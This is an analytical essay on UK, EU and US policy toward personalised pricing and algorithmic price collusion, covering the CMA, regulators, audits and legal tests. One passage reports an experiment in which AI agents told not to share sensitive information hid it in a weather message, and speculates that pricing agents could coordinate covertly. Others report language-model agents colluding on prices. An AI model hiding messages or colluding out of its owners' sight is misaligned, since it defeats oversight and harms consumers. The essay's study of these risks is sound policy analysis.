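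If Instacart's account is right, these were not personalised prices by the CMA's definition, because they did not depend on what the company thought each shopper would pay. They resemble Amazon's DVD prices in 2000, which Amazon also described as random tests. But a retailer that runs such tests can learn which shoppers react to a higher price, which it needs to know to personalise prices later. The episode also shows how hard it is to interpret an audit, since the volunteers could prove that prices differed but not why.

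Retailers also vary prices by delivery address. Aparicio, Metzman and Rigobon (2024), cited by Rhodes and Zhou, found that as retailers used algorithmic pricing more, the price of the same product at the same time differed more between US postcodes. Postcode prices fall between public and personal prices. A competitor can find them by typing in a postcode, so they would not hide much cheating.

Most of these methods measure the price shown on the page, and firms have good reasons to personalise elsewhere. Rhodes and Zhou note that companies often send personal discounts by email or through an app to avoid annoying customers, citing the app coupons of the US supermarket chain Kroger. They also describe "sticky targeting", in which a site sets a price for one visitor and then shows it to everybody for a short while. An auditor who compared two shoppers at the same moment would see no difference.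 Measurements of list prices therefore give only a minimum for the extent of personalised pricing, and the true figure could be much higher.

The potential profit from detailed data is large enough to make hidden personalisation plausible. Benjamin Shiller, in a study that Rhodes and Zhou cite, estimated that Netflix could have raised its profit by about 13% by basing its prices on people's web browsing, but hardly at all by using only demographic information. The estimate covers one company's prices and leaves out the response from competitors that traps both headphone sites. It therefore helps explain why a firm would start personalising, but doesn't show whether the firm would still be better off once its rivals had followed.

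### Does any market have both?

No study mentioned so far has found software-driven collusion and personalised pricing together in one market. The evidence that software softens competition comes mainly from petrol stations and rented apartments, where the software sets prices by pump or flat rather than by customer. The evidence of targeted offers comes from studies of retail and travel sites that did not test for collusion. Hotels come closest to having both, since booking sites have offered members lower prices and competing hotels have used the same pricing software. But that software set prices by room category, and a US appeals court found no unlawful agreement among the hotels.

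The CMA's argument predicts this pattern, but the pattern is weak support for it because the usual research methods would probably miss a market with both collusion and personalised pricing. Economists look for collusion in posted prices, which they can collect in bulk. Auditors look for personalisation by comparing what different people see on one site, which doesn't show whether that site's competitors are holding prices up. If a colluding market had many private discounts, economists would see ordinary collusion in the posted prices, while auditors would see ordinary couponing.

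Petrol may be the best market in which to look for both personalised pricing and algorithmic collusion. Margins calculated from pump prices leave out loyalty-card and app discounts, so the rise in margins that Assad and colleagues found may overstate the increase some drivers paid. Receipts from towns where both stations had adopted the software would show how much of the increase remained after discounts. If targeted discounts grew after adoption and offset most of the extra margin, the CMA's argument would have its first direct support from a real market. If the stations kept the extra margin while giving different drivers different discounts, that would be the outcome the CMA thought very unlikely.

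## What the CMA and other authorities have said and done

Since 2018 the CMA has kept working on both personalised pricing and algorithmic collusion, but mostly in separate documents and under separate laws. It deals with personalised pricing mainly under consumer law, which covers what a business tells its customers and how fairly it treats them, and with collusion under competition law, which covers what a business arranges with its rivals. In November 2024 it warned businesses about collusion through pricing software. Five days later it opened a separate project on how firms change prices with demand, the *Dynamic pricing project* (2024).

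### Personalised pricing

The CMA inherited its basic view of personalised pricing from the Office of Fair Trading. In a 2013 economics paper, the office argued that competition authorities might have reason to worry if competition was weak, if the pricing was particularly complex or hard for customers to see, or if firms had to spend a lot to personalise prices. The CMA took a similar view in 2018 and repeated these conditions in its 2021 paper on algorithms.

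The condition about cost is the least obvious. In the earlier example, the two headphone sites sell rival brands and know every customer's tastes. When the competing sites start to personalise, customers pay different prices but buy the same headphones as before. If the software costs each site £300 a day, the sites together spend £600 a day without anyone getting a product they like better.

The condition about competition matters most for the 2018 argument. In the same example, sites that personalise make £1,000 a day each if they compete and £3,500 each if they collude. The CMA considers personalised pricing beneficial in many cases because it can let a firm sell to people who would not pay its usual price, and help a newcomer win customers with targeted discounts. That view would be much harder to hold if firms that personalised their prices often colluded too.

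In 2021 the CMA found little evidence that online retailers were advertising different prices to different people. It suggested that retailers might fear looking unfair and so prefer methods that customers find harder to spot. One of its examples was an allegation that the website of Staples, a US office supplies chain, varied its prices with the shopper's distance from a competitor's shop. The CMA expects personalised prices to be lower for customers who have more sellers to choose from, other things being equal. Such a discount suggests that the seller is still competing for the customers who get it, since colluding shops would have less reason to offer one.

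The clearest harm that the CMA described was in insurance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, had found that some home and motor insurers worked out which customers were likely to renew and then raised those customers' prices every year. Older people suffered most, and over time some customers' prices at least doubled. Since January 2022, the FCA has banned insurers from quoting renewing home and motor customers more than they would quote equivalent new customers.

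The CMA had earlier suggested that colluding firms might use targeted discounts to fight off a newcomer. In 2021 it also discussed such discounts under predatory pricing, where a firm accepts temporary losses to drive out a competitor, but did not connect them with collusion.

The reasoning about disclosure in the CMA's 2025 update on dynamic pricing probably also applies to prices based on personal data, which the update does not cover. Consumer law does not generally prohibit a pricing method, but a firm has to explain how its prices work if the average customer needs to know this to make an informed decision. With dynamic pricing, customers might need to know that prices can change, what makes them change, and how high or low they could go. Most of the firms that spoke to the CMA did not expressly tell customers that they used dynamic pricing.

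By the same test, site A might have to tell a keen visitor that her £100 price depends on her browsing history. If she also needed to know the range of prices, A might have to add that other people pay as little as £60, and site B could read that too.

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gave the CMA the power to decide for itself that a firm has broken consumer law, and to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Under the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for what its AI agents do in the same way as for what its employees do, even if another company designed the agent. The guidance does not mention personalised pricing, but it requires offers and price reductions to be genuine, so a retailer whose agent chose who got a voucher would have to check that the discount was real. In November 2026, when Meta launched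 its personal agent Muse in the UK, the CMA (2026) repeated that the ordinary consumer rules apply to such products.

Personalised pricing is not among the CMA's stated enforcement priorities. The consumer section of its *Annual Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026) lists false information, hidden fees, fake reviews, aggressive selling and unfair contract terms. A retailer could charge two people different prices without doing any of these things. The first investigations under the CMA's new powers concern price transparency and misleading website design. According to *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026), there had been 20 investigations by October 2026, and the CMA had imposed more than £11.8 million in fines since April.

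### Algorithmic collusion

The CMA has become more worried about algorithmic collusion since 2018, and more confident that the law covers at least some of it. In 2018 it saw competitors using the same supplier of pricing software as the most immediate danger. By 2021 there was more reason to take software that learns seriously, because Calvano and colleagues had published their simulations and an early version of the German petrol study had found that margins rose by about 9% at stations with local competitors. Margins began to rise only about a year after the software had spread, which suggested that it had taken time to learn. The CMA concluded that collusion would be "an increasingly significant risk" if more complex pricing algorithms became widespread.

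It was not clear how widespread pricing algorithms were. In a European Commission inquiry in 2017, about 28% of the firms that replied used software to track prices and then adjust their own. In a Portuguese survey two years later, only about 8% used pricing algorithms.

Amazon, Airbnb and other platforms offer tools that help their sellers or hosts set prices. In 2021, the CMA called it an open question whether these tools find the best price for each user independently. When deciding which algorithms to investigate, it expected the risk of harm to be greater where most firms in a market used the same one. It also described an allegation that Booking.com and Expedia had pushed hotels down their search results for offering cheaper rooms on rival sites. If the allegation was right, the platforms were using their ranking algorithms to punish price cuts, which is one of the things collusion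 requires.

In 2021 the CMA was also unsure whether an authority could object to firms that coordinated through a common supplier, or whose software learned to collude, if the firms had no direct contact or "meeting of minds". It has since become much firmer about suppliers. Its *Pricing algorithms and competition law* (2024) says that a firm may be breaking the law if it could reasonably foresee that the prices recommended to it draw on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody has told it. Not knowing how the software works is no excuse, and the supplier can be liable as well. The CMA's examples of confidential information include pricing plans, stock levels and spare capacity. They do not include private discounts, but site A's plan to email vouchers to half its visitors would surely count as a pricing plan.

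By March 2026 the CMA was stating without qualification that exchanging information indirectly through an algorithm provider can be illegal under UK law. It had also extended its leniency policy to firms that report exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm. This could matter a good deal, because the provider's clients have access to emails and software settings that an outsider would struggle to get.

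The CMA is less definite about software that learns to collude without any shared data. It cites experiments by Fish and colleagues in which language models arrived at high prices, and a finding by Keppo and colleagues that having more agents, and more varied ones, can reduce the risk. It accepts that researchers have not reached an overall consensus. It advises firms that use language models for pricing to test how the wording of prompts affects the results, and to consider telling the models explicitly not to collude.

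In 2018 the CMA thought that firms could in principle collude on personalised prices if they pooled their data. The CMA also mentions an experiment by Motwani and colleagues, which found that AI agents told not to share sensitive information directly could learn to hide it in a message about the weather. The CMA does not connect the two, but pricing agents that sent each other hidden messages could pool data while the firms that owned them believed there was no communication.

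The Annual Plan mentions algorithmic collusion by name, but not personalised pricing. The CMA promises "a particular focus on deterring algorithmic collusion" and says it will scan markets for signs of it.

### Whether the CMA still holds its 2018 view

The CMA does not appear to have repeated, qualified or withdrawn its view that tacit collusion and personalised pricing are unlikely to coexist. The 2021 paper builds on the 2018 one and discusses both practices, but its assessment of collusion does not address whether personalised prices would make collusion harder. In its March 2026 article on AI and collusion, the CMA cites the 2018 paper only to show how much businesses already relied on algorithms. The same article lists personalised offers among the benefits of algorithmic pricing and collusion among the risks, but does not discuss how one affects the other.

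Five days later, the CMA published research on AI agents, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), which covers both personalisation and what it calls "agentic collusion" but treats them as separate concerns. An agent that knows a customer well might find her tailored deals, or might steer her towards expensive products without her noticing. Agents that set prices for competing businesses might weaken competition between them. *AI and consumer markets*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, also treats exploitation through personalised pricing and collusion between agents as separate concerns.

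However, the CMA's example of a shopping agent connects the two. The agent monitors prices, negotiates offers and switches suppliers for its user. Such agents could undermine collusion or help sellers watch each other, depending on whether they reveal one seller's offer to another. The 2026 research does not discuss this.

The CMA has not said since 2018 whether it still expects personalised prices to reduce the risk of collusion. This is weak evidence that it has changed its mind, because the 2018 paper set out economic theory, while much of what followed is advice to businesses, which can obey the law on personalised pricing and on collusion without knowing how the two interact. But the 2018 view is older than most of the evidence on learning algorithms and all of the evidence on language models, and the CMA has since raised its estimate of the risk of collusion. It would therefore be a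 mistake to cite the 2018 view as the CMA's current policy.

### The hotels investigation

On 24 February 2026 the CMA opened an investigation into the hotel groups Hilton, IHG and Marriott and the US property data company CoStar, which owns the hotel data tool STR. It announced the investigation on 2 March (Zekaria, 2026). The CMA suspects that the hotel groups used STR to share competitively sensitive information, which could infringe the Chapter I prohibition on anti-competitive agreements and concerted practices.

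When it announced the case, the CMA said that competing firms are normally uncertain about what their rivals will do, and that sharing sensitive information, even through a third party, reduces that uncertainty and makes it easier for them to coordinate. The CMA did not specify which data it suspects the hotels of sharing. *CMA investigates Hilton, IHG and Marriott over alleged hotel data sharing*, a short news summary from Briefly, says that hotels commonly use platforms like STR to track occupancy, average daily room prices and revenue per available room.

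Figures like these can reveal something about discounts, even though they are not prices a guest could book. Suppose a hotel sells 80 rooms a night at £120. If it secretly sells 20 of them for £90 instead, its average price falls to £112.50, while its advertised price stays the same. A rival that saw this average would know that something had happened. If the rival saw only the average for five similar hotels, it would see a fall from £120 to £118.50 and would not know which hotel was responsible.

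Such data would therefore be less useful for policing a collusive price the more hotels each figure combines and the later competitors see it. The cartels that shared only their total sales faced the same limitation. None of this is evidence that the companies under investigation colluded or used STR in this way.

The case also differs from RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords. The CMA has described STR as a data analytics tool, and the suspicion it has stated is about shared information, not recommended prices. It has not suggested that personalised prices are involved.

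CoStar said it was surprised by the CMA's interest in a benchmarking platform that companies and governments had used for decades, according to HOTELS's *UK watchdog opens probe into three hotel chains and CoStar*. CoStar, Hilton and IHG said they were cooperating. Marriott did not immediately comment.

The CMA has published no finding in the case. As of June 2026, the CMA's *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026) gave August 2026 as the end of the first round of information gathering. The CMA had not yet decided whether it had enough evidence to issue a statement of objections, which sets out its provisional case against a company. It appears not to have announced any decision since then, either to issue one or to close the case. Many investigations never reach that stage, and a company that did receive a statement of objections could respond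 before the CMA made a final decision.

### Other authorities

The OECD also considered the two practices separately. The background paper for its 2017 discussion of algorithms and collusion distinguished software that monitors competitors' prices, software that moves prices in parallel, software that sends signals to competitors, and software that learns to collude. In 2018 its competition and consumer committees discussed personalised pricing as a question for consumer, data protection and discrimination law as well as competition law. Its 2023 paper, *Algorithmic competition*, covered both collusion and harmful conduct by individual firms. No authority appears to have built a policy on the CMA's idea that one practice might help to prevent the other.

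The European Commission has looked for both personalised pricing and algorithmic collusion, though it found little personalised pricing. The UK has no equivalent of the EU rule that traders must disclose automated personalised prices, so the CMA relies on the general duty not to mislead customers or leave out important information.

In its best-known case involving pricing software, the Commission fined the electronics makers Asus, Denon & Marantz, Philips and Pioneer a total of more than €111 million in 2018 for preventing online retailers from setting their own prices. The case did not concern collusion between rivals or personalised prices. Many other retailers used software that automatically followed their competitors' prices, so a manufacturer that made one cheap retailer raise its price could raise prices at other shops too, without contacting them. This would have worked much less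 well if the cheap retailer had offered its discounts privately, where the other shops' software could not detect them.

Some national authorities in Europe have also pursued common suppliers. The CMA noted in 2021 that Spain's competition authority was investigating whether estate agency networks and software companies had used brokerage software to coordinate prices and other terms. The Spanish authority fined several of them later that year.

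In the United States, states have gone further than the federal government with new rules. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025. A business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price must generally display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1,000. The National Retail Federation, a trade group, argued that the compulsory notice violated retailers' freedom of speech, but a federal judge dismissed its case.

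Unlike the CMA's definition, New York's law describes personalised pricing as a kind of dynamic pricing and applies whether or not the seller was trying to predict what the customer would pay. An emailed discount could therefore need the notice if an algorithm chose the recipient based on past purchases. The notice does not reveal what anyone else pays, so it would do little to help site B discover how much site A was charging its other customers.

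The FTC has taken a similar approach with fewer powers. In August 2026 it said it could not ban personalised pricing under its current authority, but would act against companies that failed to meet its disclosure requirements, according to TechSpot's *The FTC is cracking down on companies* (2026).

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, targets coordination through common pricing algorithms. It defines such an algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, confidential or not, to influence a price or other commercial term. The law bans using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and bans coercing someone else into adopting the price that one recommends. It also makes it easier to start a case, because a complaint alleging a conspiracy no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. It does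 not ban tacit collusion between firms that each use their own software.

In 2025 New York also passed a law against software that coordinates rents between landlords. Its law on personalised prices dates from the same year, and neither law relies on a theory of how the two practices affect each other. A supplier that set personalised prices for both headphone sites could fall under both kinds of law. Customers in New York would have to see the notice, and in California the supplier's use of both sites' data could make its software a common pricing algorithm.

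## What the argument implies for enforcement

### Choosing cases

Competition authorities receive more complaints than they can investigate. The CMA wrote its 2018 paper partly to identify features of markets and algorithms that would help it decide which complaints to prioritise. It suggested looking for software that prices in a simple, predictable way, such as by matching rivals, and for markets where many firms use similar algorithms. It expected pricing software to matter most in markets where firms were already close to colluding, because the software might be the "last piece of the puzzle".

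If the CMA's argument holds, extensive personalised pricing is a reason to rank a market as a lower risk for tacit collusion. How extensive it is depends on how much of the margin customers get back. Suppose both headphone sites charge a list price of £100 for a pair that costs them £40. If each sends a £40 voucher to one buyer in ten, the average buyer pays £96, and the vouchers return about 7% of the margin. If eight buyers in ten get a voucher, the average price is £68, and the vouchers return more than half the margin. Advertised member prices should have little effect on the ranking because rivals can match them, even though they are the personalised prices an authority can see most easily.

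The argument may hold only in some markets. Private discounts are a weak reason to rank a market lower if firms notice each customer they lose and have few rivals to suspect, as in broadband. If the argument fails altogether, personalised pricing is a reason to rank a market higher, because collusion would do more harm. In the earlier example with two brands of headphones, colluding sites with perfect customer data each make £3,500 a day, compared with £3,000 at a single price, and buyers pay the full amount the headphones are worth to them.

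The ranking should be reversed when competing sites share a software supplier, even if the CMA is right about firms that price separately. The supplier can see the private prices that each site hides from the other, so personalised prices would make collusion more profitable without making cheating much harder to detect. An authority should therefore find out who supplies the software before it treats private discounts as evidence that collusion is unlikely. The supplier is often easy to identify. Cendyn, whose software many US hotels used, publicised its clients to other hotels, according to Sethi.

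### Looking for collusion in prices

*Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (2020) reports that economists studying cartel-rigged auctions found higher prices, less aggressive bidding and more closely correlated bids. Authorities can screen online shops for similar patterns by collecting posted prices, but this works badly when each customer sees a different price.

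Suppose a common supplier sets prices for both headphone sites, and always charges keen customers £100 and reluctant ones £60. Half the customers are keen, and each customer gets the same price from A as from B. But if an authority compares what one random visitor sees at A with what another sees at B, the prices will match only half the time, just as they would if the sites chose their personalised prices independently. To detect the coordination, the authority has to compare the prices both sites offer to the same person.

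Matching prices would still not prove collusion, since two competing sites might have similar data. Where brands have loyal customers, who gets the discounts may be a better sign. In the two-brand example, competing sites charge their own loyal customers about £67 and each other's about £53, so people get their best offer from the brand they like less. When the sites collude, they charge everyone £100 and that discount disappears. An authority could check whether sellers still make better offers to each other's customers than to their own. The test would not work for identical products, where nobody has a favourite seller.

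For this, an authority needs transaction data: what each customer paid after discounts, which offers each site sent, and ideally a way to match customers across the two sites. Collecting this data is reasonable in an investigation of a few firms, but collecting it routinely across a whole economy would seriously intrude on shoppers' privacy.

### Auditing the software

An authority can also examine the algorithm. The CMA suggested checking what the software is designed to maximise, and in particular whether it gives any weight to future profits. If it maximises the profit on each sale, giving up a sale today to keep prices high tomorrow does not serve its objective.

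Such an audit could rule out some kinds of collusion. If A's software gave tomorrow's profit a fifth of the weight of today's (a discount factor of 0.2), A could not sustain collusion with B while both could target each other's fans, because that requires a discount factor of at least 0.37. It could still collude if both had to charge everyone the same price, because the threshold would then be 0.11.

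But short-sighted software can also charge high prices. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024) models two firms with no channel for explicit or implicit collusion. Each firm's algorithm keeps revising its view of the market in response to what happens there, and both firms repeatedly return to collusive prices. An auditor who looked only for patience or punishment would find nothing wrong.

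Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a statistical audit that avoids this problem. It estimates a seller's "regret" from data the seller's own algorithm collects. Regret is roughly how much more the seller could have earned by consistently replacing one of its prices with another. If both headphone sites charge £100, either could have made about £1,500 a day more by charging a penny less, so both have high regret and fail the audit. If both charge close to £40, neither could have done better, so both pass.

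The audit suits personalised pricing unusually well. It allows sellers to have private information about demand, which could include predictions about customers, and it doesn't require rivals' prices to be similar. An authority could in principle calculate regret separately for customers labelled keen and reluctant. The seller would need to have tried enough different prices in each group to show what each price would have earned.

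It is less clear how the law should treat a failed audit. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) argues that making failure illegal would not harm the market, because good algorithms can collect the data they need to pass. Zhang (2025), in *Too Noisy to Collude?*, points out that failure does not establish collusion. A seller who is bad at pricing would also fail. A failed audit therefore seems better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of an offence.

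It could also miss some of the harm from a shared prediction model, depending on which alternative prices it considers. In the example by Jo and colleagues, where each site can charge only £100 or £60, both sites would pass an audit that considered only those two prices, because each earns more by following the shared prediction than by ignoring it. They might fail an audit that also considered £99.

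### Bans and published prices

If the CMA's argument holds, banning personalised pricing would remove the private discounts that make collusion hard to sustain. In the two-brand example, a ban would also make cheating less tempting. It would raise the two sites' profits at their customers' expense even if they never colluded. But a ban can make collusion slightly harder if firms' predictions are poor, so an authority needs to know how accurate the predictions are before it can tell whether a ban would make collusion easier or harder. If the two sites collude through a common supplier, a ban would limit them to one price each, but the supplier could still recommend £100 to both.

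Narrower rules can have a similar side effect. British insurers may not charge renewing customers more than new ones. This protects loyal customers, but it also makes poaching more expensive, because an insurer that cuts its price for newcomers has to cut it for renewals too. In the headphone example, a site that secretly undercuts a collusive price of £100 gains £1,125 a day if it can target the other brand's fans, but only £125 if it has to offer its own fans the same deal. In insurance, the benefit to loyal customers may well justify this side effect, but an authority should weigh the two before copying the rule elsewhere.

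Publishing every price would help shoppers see what others pay, but it would also let rivals check for secret discounts. Authorities can give customers some of the benefit without this risk. They could require a site to show each visitor its standard price next to her own, so that she would know if she was paying more. Rivals can already see the standard price. Authorities could also collect the full record of discounts in confidence.

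### Limits on shared data

The US government's settlement with RealPage restricts the use of competitors' non-public data in rent recommendations. Sethi argues that this is not enough, and cites Harrington's view that the "source of harm is shared objective, not shared data". A supplier can find a profitable collusive price without combining its clients' records:

1. It recommends a small price rise to both sites at the same time.
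2. It looks at each site's own sales to see whether that site's profit went up.
3. It repeats this until profits stop rising.

With one price for everyone, the headphone supplier would stop at £60, because adding another pound would lose all the reluctant customers. It would have to jump past £80 to find a more profitable price. But if each site can label its visitors accurately, the supplier can raise the price separately for each group, stopping at £60 for reluctant customers and continuing to £100 for keen ones. Personalised pricing therefore makes a limit on data sharing easier to get around.

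Such limits are still useful because they make it harder for a supplier to predict what customers will pay and to notice when a client cheats, but they don't change the supplier's goal. Sethi would bar firms from continuing to use a supplier that had coordinated their prices. Marty and Warin (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, mention the blunter option of making competitors use different suppliers. This would also deprive firms of forecasts based on a wider range of data, so it makes most sense in markets with few sellers and several good suppliers.

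Merger control can help keep several suppliers in business. Marty and Warin suggest that authorities may need to review purchases of small pricing-software companies that hold valuable data, even below the usual size thresholds for deals. RealPage bought its largest competitor for $300 million, which doubled its market share to 80%, according to the complaints that Sethi cites.

### Adding noise to the data

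Zhang proposes another limit on shared algorithms. Regulators would require random errors in the pooled data these algorithms use, to make it harder for firms to settle on a collusive price.

In Zhang's model, two firms sell similar products, and each charges all its customers the same price. If their prices are p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells a₁ − b₁p₁ + cp₂ units. Each firm knows its own basic demand, a, but relies on the shared algorithm to estimate the other's. A firm that overestimates its rival's demand expects the rival to charge more, so it raises its own price. For each unit of error, it raises the price by

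K = c/(4b₁b₂ − c²).

The firms then coordinate in three steps:

1. Each calculates its competitive price using the noisy estimate.
2. The higher of the two prices becomes the target.
3. In every round, each firm closes a fixed share, g, of the gap between its price and the target.

Let n be the scale of the noise. Theorem 6 gives the number of rounds after which both prices are within a distance e of the target, with at most a probability x of failure:

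rounds = ln(K × n × ln(1/x)/e) / ln(1/(1 − g)).

More noise means more rounds, but it also leads honest firms to set the wrong prices. Theorem 7 therefore sets an upper limit on n, based on how much profit and consumer benefit the regulator is willing to put at risk.

This may cause only a short delay. Suppose costs are zero, each firm's basic demand is 100, b is 1 and c is 0.5, so the competitive price is about £67. If a regulator wants to be 95% sure that noise won't reduce consumers' benefit by more than 5%, Zhang's formula limits n to about 2.8. Firms that close a fifth of the gap each round and stop when they are within 10p then need about 11 rounds. Doubling the noise adds only three more. Software that changes prices every hour would finish within a day.

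Under the formula, the delay grows logarithmically with noise, so each doubling of the noise adds the same small number of rounds, although Zhang describes the growth as quick. The derivation also shows only that this many rounds are enough, and the firms may need fewer.

Noise can also raise the price the firms end up charging, which is a more serious problem. If the firms are identical and have exact data, both start at £67 and stay there, because the target is also £67. With noisy data, their estimates will usually lead one firm to start at a higher price than the other, and that price becomes the target. If n is 10, they settle about £1 above the competitive price on average. This result follows from Zhang's assumption about how the target is chosen, and a different rule might avoid it.

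Firms could also ask the algorithm for the same estimate many times and take the average. Zhang proves that some noise always remains, but averaging 100 estimates would reduce the typical error to a tenth of its original size. A regulator could prevent this by having the algorithm return the same noisy estimate every time.

An experiment with AI reasoning agents gives another reason to doubt Zhang's proposal. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that random changes in demand of up to 15%, 35% and 50% barely affected how well the agents colluded. Their index of profit above the competitive level was 0.44 without noise and between 0.45 and 0.48 with it. This is only indirect evidence about the proposal, because the noise was in demand rather than in pooled data.

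Noise might be more useful against a supplier that polices private discounts. If its records of A's vouchers contained random errors, the supplier would sometimes miss cheating or suspect an innocent client. But a supplier with thousands of records could average out most of the errors, so the noise would hide a few secret vouchers much better than it would hide a large campaign.

### Which law applies

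No single law covers both personalised pricing and algorithmic collusion. In the UK and the EU, the main possibilities are:

| Conduct | Legal route | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals coordinate prices directly or through a supplier | Ban on anti-competitive agreements | Needs an agreement or some form of practical cooperation |
| A dominant firm exploits customers with personalised prices | Ban on abuse of dominance | Most sellers are not dominant |
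| A seller misleads customers about how it sets prices | Consumer law | Honest disclosure may be enough to comply |
| A seller misuses personal data to set prices | Data protection law | Concerns the use of data, not how high the price is |
| A seller charges people more because of a protected characteristic, such as race | Equality law | Leaves most price differences alone |

Bergqvist and Marinova (2025), in *Unlocking Manufacturer Utopia*, argue that the EU should use its ban on abuse of dominance, in particular Article 102(a) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, against harmful personalised prices. They found no case that had tested this, and they describe the existing case law as underdeveloped and in some respects hostile to the idea. Cases may be lacking partly because the practice has been hard to find. They cite research on this point, including a 2020 article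 by Axel Gautier, Ashwin Ittoo and Pieter Van Cleynenbreugel on algorithms, price discrimination and collusion.

Bergqvist and Marinova also count customers' sense of unfairness as a harm, even where economists would see no loss. In a competitive market, customers can punish a seller they think unfair by going elsewhere. They have less choice if the seller is dominant, so it is sensible to limit enforcement to dominant sellers. But people can resent only price differences they know about, so a seller could avoid causing this harm by keeping its prices secret. Bergqvist and Marinova accept that practices customers can't detect may need regulation outside competition law.

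Even a dominant firm may be free to offer targeted discounts. Wardhaugh (2021), in *Response to CMA Paper*, told the CMA that selective discounts for customers who might switch comply with competition law if the price stays above the relevant measure of cost. Wardhaugh would also leave discrimination based on protected characteristics mainly to the equality regulator, with help from the CMA.

None of these laws clearly covers two sellers that are not dominant, never communicate, describe their prices honestly and still charge high personalised prices. Wardhaugh doubted that the CMA's powers were sufficient, and suggested a tool like one the European Commission was then considering for structural problems across whole markets. The gap is narrower in the UK than this implies, because the CMA can remedy coordination through a market investigation without proving an agreement.

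Marty and Warin discuss shifting the burden of proof to firms in markets with few sellers, heavy use of algorithms and parallel high prices that costs do not explain. These firms would have to show that their software worked independently. But personalised prices may not look parallel, so this rule would miss cases in which private prices conceal coordination.

### Can tacit collusion by software count as an agreement?

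Sethi argues that existing US law can often reach algorithmic collusion. In Sethi's view, courts permit ordinary tacit collusion because it is hard to prove and remedy, not because the firms are acting independently.

Courts have intervened when firms coordinated by means they could easily have avoided, which lawyers call a tacit agreement. In one case, a Washington estate agent announced at a private dinner with competitors that he was raising his commission from 6% to 7%, and said he did not care what the others did. Several followed. The announcement gave customers no useful information, and a court could forbid such conduct without interfering in normal competition.

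Sethi puts collusive pricing software in the same category and proposes a different test for each type. Experts could read the code of a rule-based algorithm. They could run a copy of a learning algorithm in a simulated market, make its rival cut prices, and see whether the algorithm retaliates. When firms share a software supplier, courts could use Harrington's test of whether subscribers' prices rise as more firms subscribe. If the software failed its test, a court could order the firm to change or delete it, but the firm would still be free to choose its own prices.

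Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the FTC, objected to treating software differently from people. Her test was to replace the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob is allowed to watch a competitor's prices and respond to them, so is a computer. Sethi replies that a court can inspect and remove a collusive rule in software, but not one in a person's mind.

That reply depends on separating collusive rules from competitive ones, which is harder than Sethi suggests. One of Sethi's "unambiguous" examples of a collusive rule, setting a price at 0.998 times a rival's, always undercuts the rival, and prices would keep falling if both sites used it. Matching a rival's price cut can discourage the rival from making it, but customers also get the lower price. With only two sellers, even fully competitive firms take account of each other's prices. The simulated test for learning software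 is more convincing because it tracks how the software behaves over time.

Another difficulty is that US courts have not accepted the theory. In the hotel case, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, the appeals court treated separate decisions to use the same software as lawful parallel conduct, even if each hotel expected its rivals to do the same. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Sethi thinks the court should have asked whether the hotels were coordinating through a means they could have avoided.

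Enforcement would also miss some harm. In the models of Cho and Williams and of Xu and colleagues, prices can be high without any scheme of reward and punishment for a test to find. One of Sethi's proposed remedies, stopping learning software from using rivals' past prices, would not help, because the programs Xu and colleagues tested had no memory of past prices. Sethi's theory is most useful against software that reacts to rivals and against common suppliers, and less useful against two sites that can't see each other's personalised prices and have both settled on high ones.

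### When the discounts disappear

Suppose the two headphone brands compete. Each site posts a price of about £67 and emails vouchers to the other brand's fans, who can then buy for about £53. A third of customers use a voucher, so the average buyer pays about £62. In March both sites start using the same pricing tool, and by June the vouchers have stopped. The posted prices haven't moved, so a screen based on them would find nothing. But everyone now pays £67, and each site's daily profit has risen from £1,111 to £1,333.

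The change is suspicious because neither site would gain by making it alone. If A stopped sending vouchers while B continued, A would lose £222 a day. Once both have stopped, either could earn another £222 a day by sending them again. US courts treat conduct against a firm's own interest as possible evidence of an agreement, because such conduct may make sense only if the firm expects its rival to do the same.

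There are also innocent explanations. A new privacy rule might have raised the cost of targeting above £222 a day, and each site would then have stopped on its own. The sites might have learned from the tool that most vouchers went to people who would have bought anyway. Or they might have moved the discounts to an app.

The authority should start with receipts and voucher records from before and after the change, including those of any sellers that did not adopt the tool. If A adopted the tool first and dropped its vouchers while B was still sending them, A probably had its own reasons for dropping them. If the vouchers stopped only once both sites had the tool, coordination is more likely.

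It should then run a copy of the tool twice with the same customer data, once with B listed as another client and once with B listed as an outsider. If the tool recommends vouchers for B's fans only when B is an outsider, it is protecting one client from another. That result would be much stronger evidence than the timing, because higher costs or poor targeting would affect both runs equally.

The legal outcome might depend on what the supplier told the sites. In the *Eturas* case, which Marty and Warin describe, an online booking system used by dozens of travel agencies capped their discounts at 3%. The European Court of Justice held in 2016 that agencies could be part of a concerted practice if they knew about the cap and did not object. A message telling both headphone sites that the tool would stop poaching discounts would look very similar to this. If the supplier said nothing and the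 sites had no reason to suspect what the tool was doing, the case against them would be much weaker. In the UK, a market investigation might then be the better route.

If the authority finds coordination, it should require the tool to advise each site as if the other were not a client, or make the sites use separate suppliers. It should let the sites send private vouchers, because banning personalised prices would prevent them from restoring the discounts their customers had lost.
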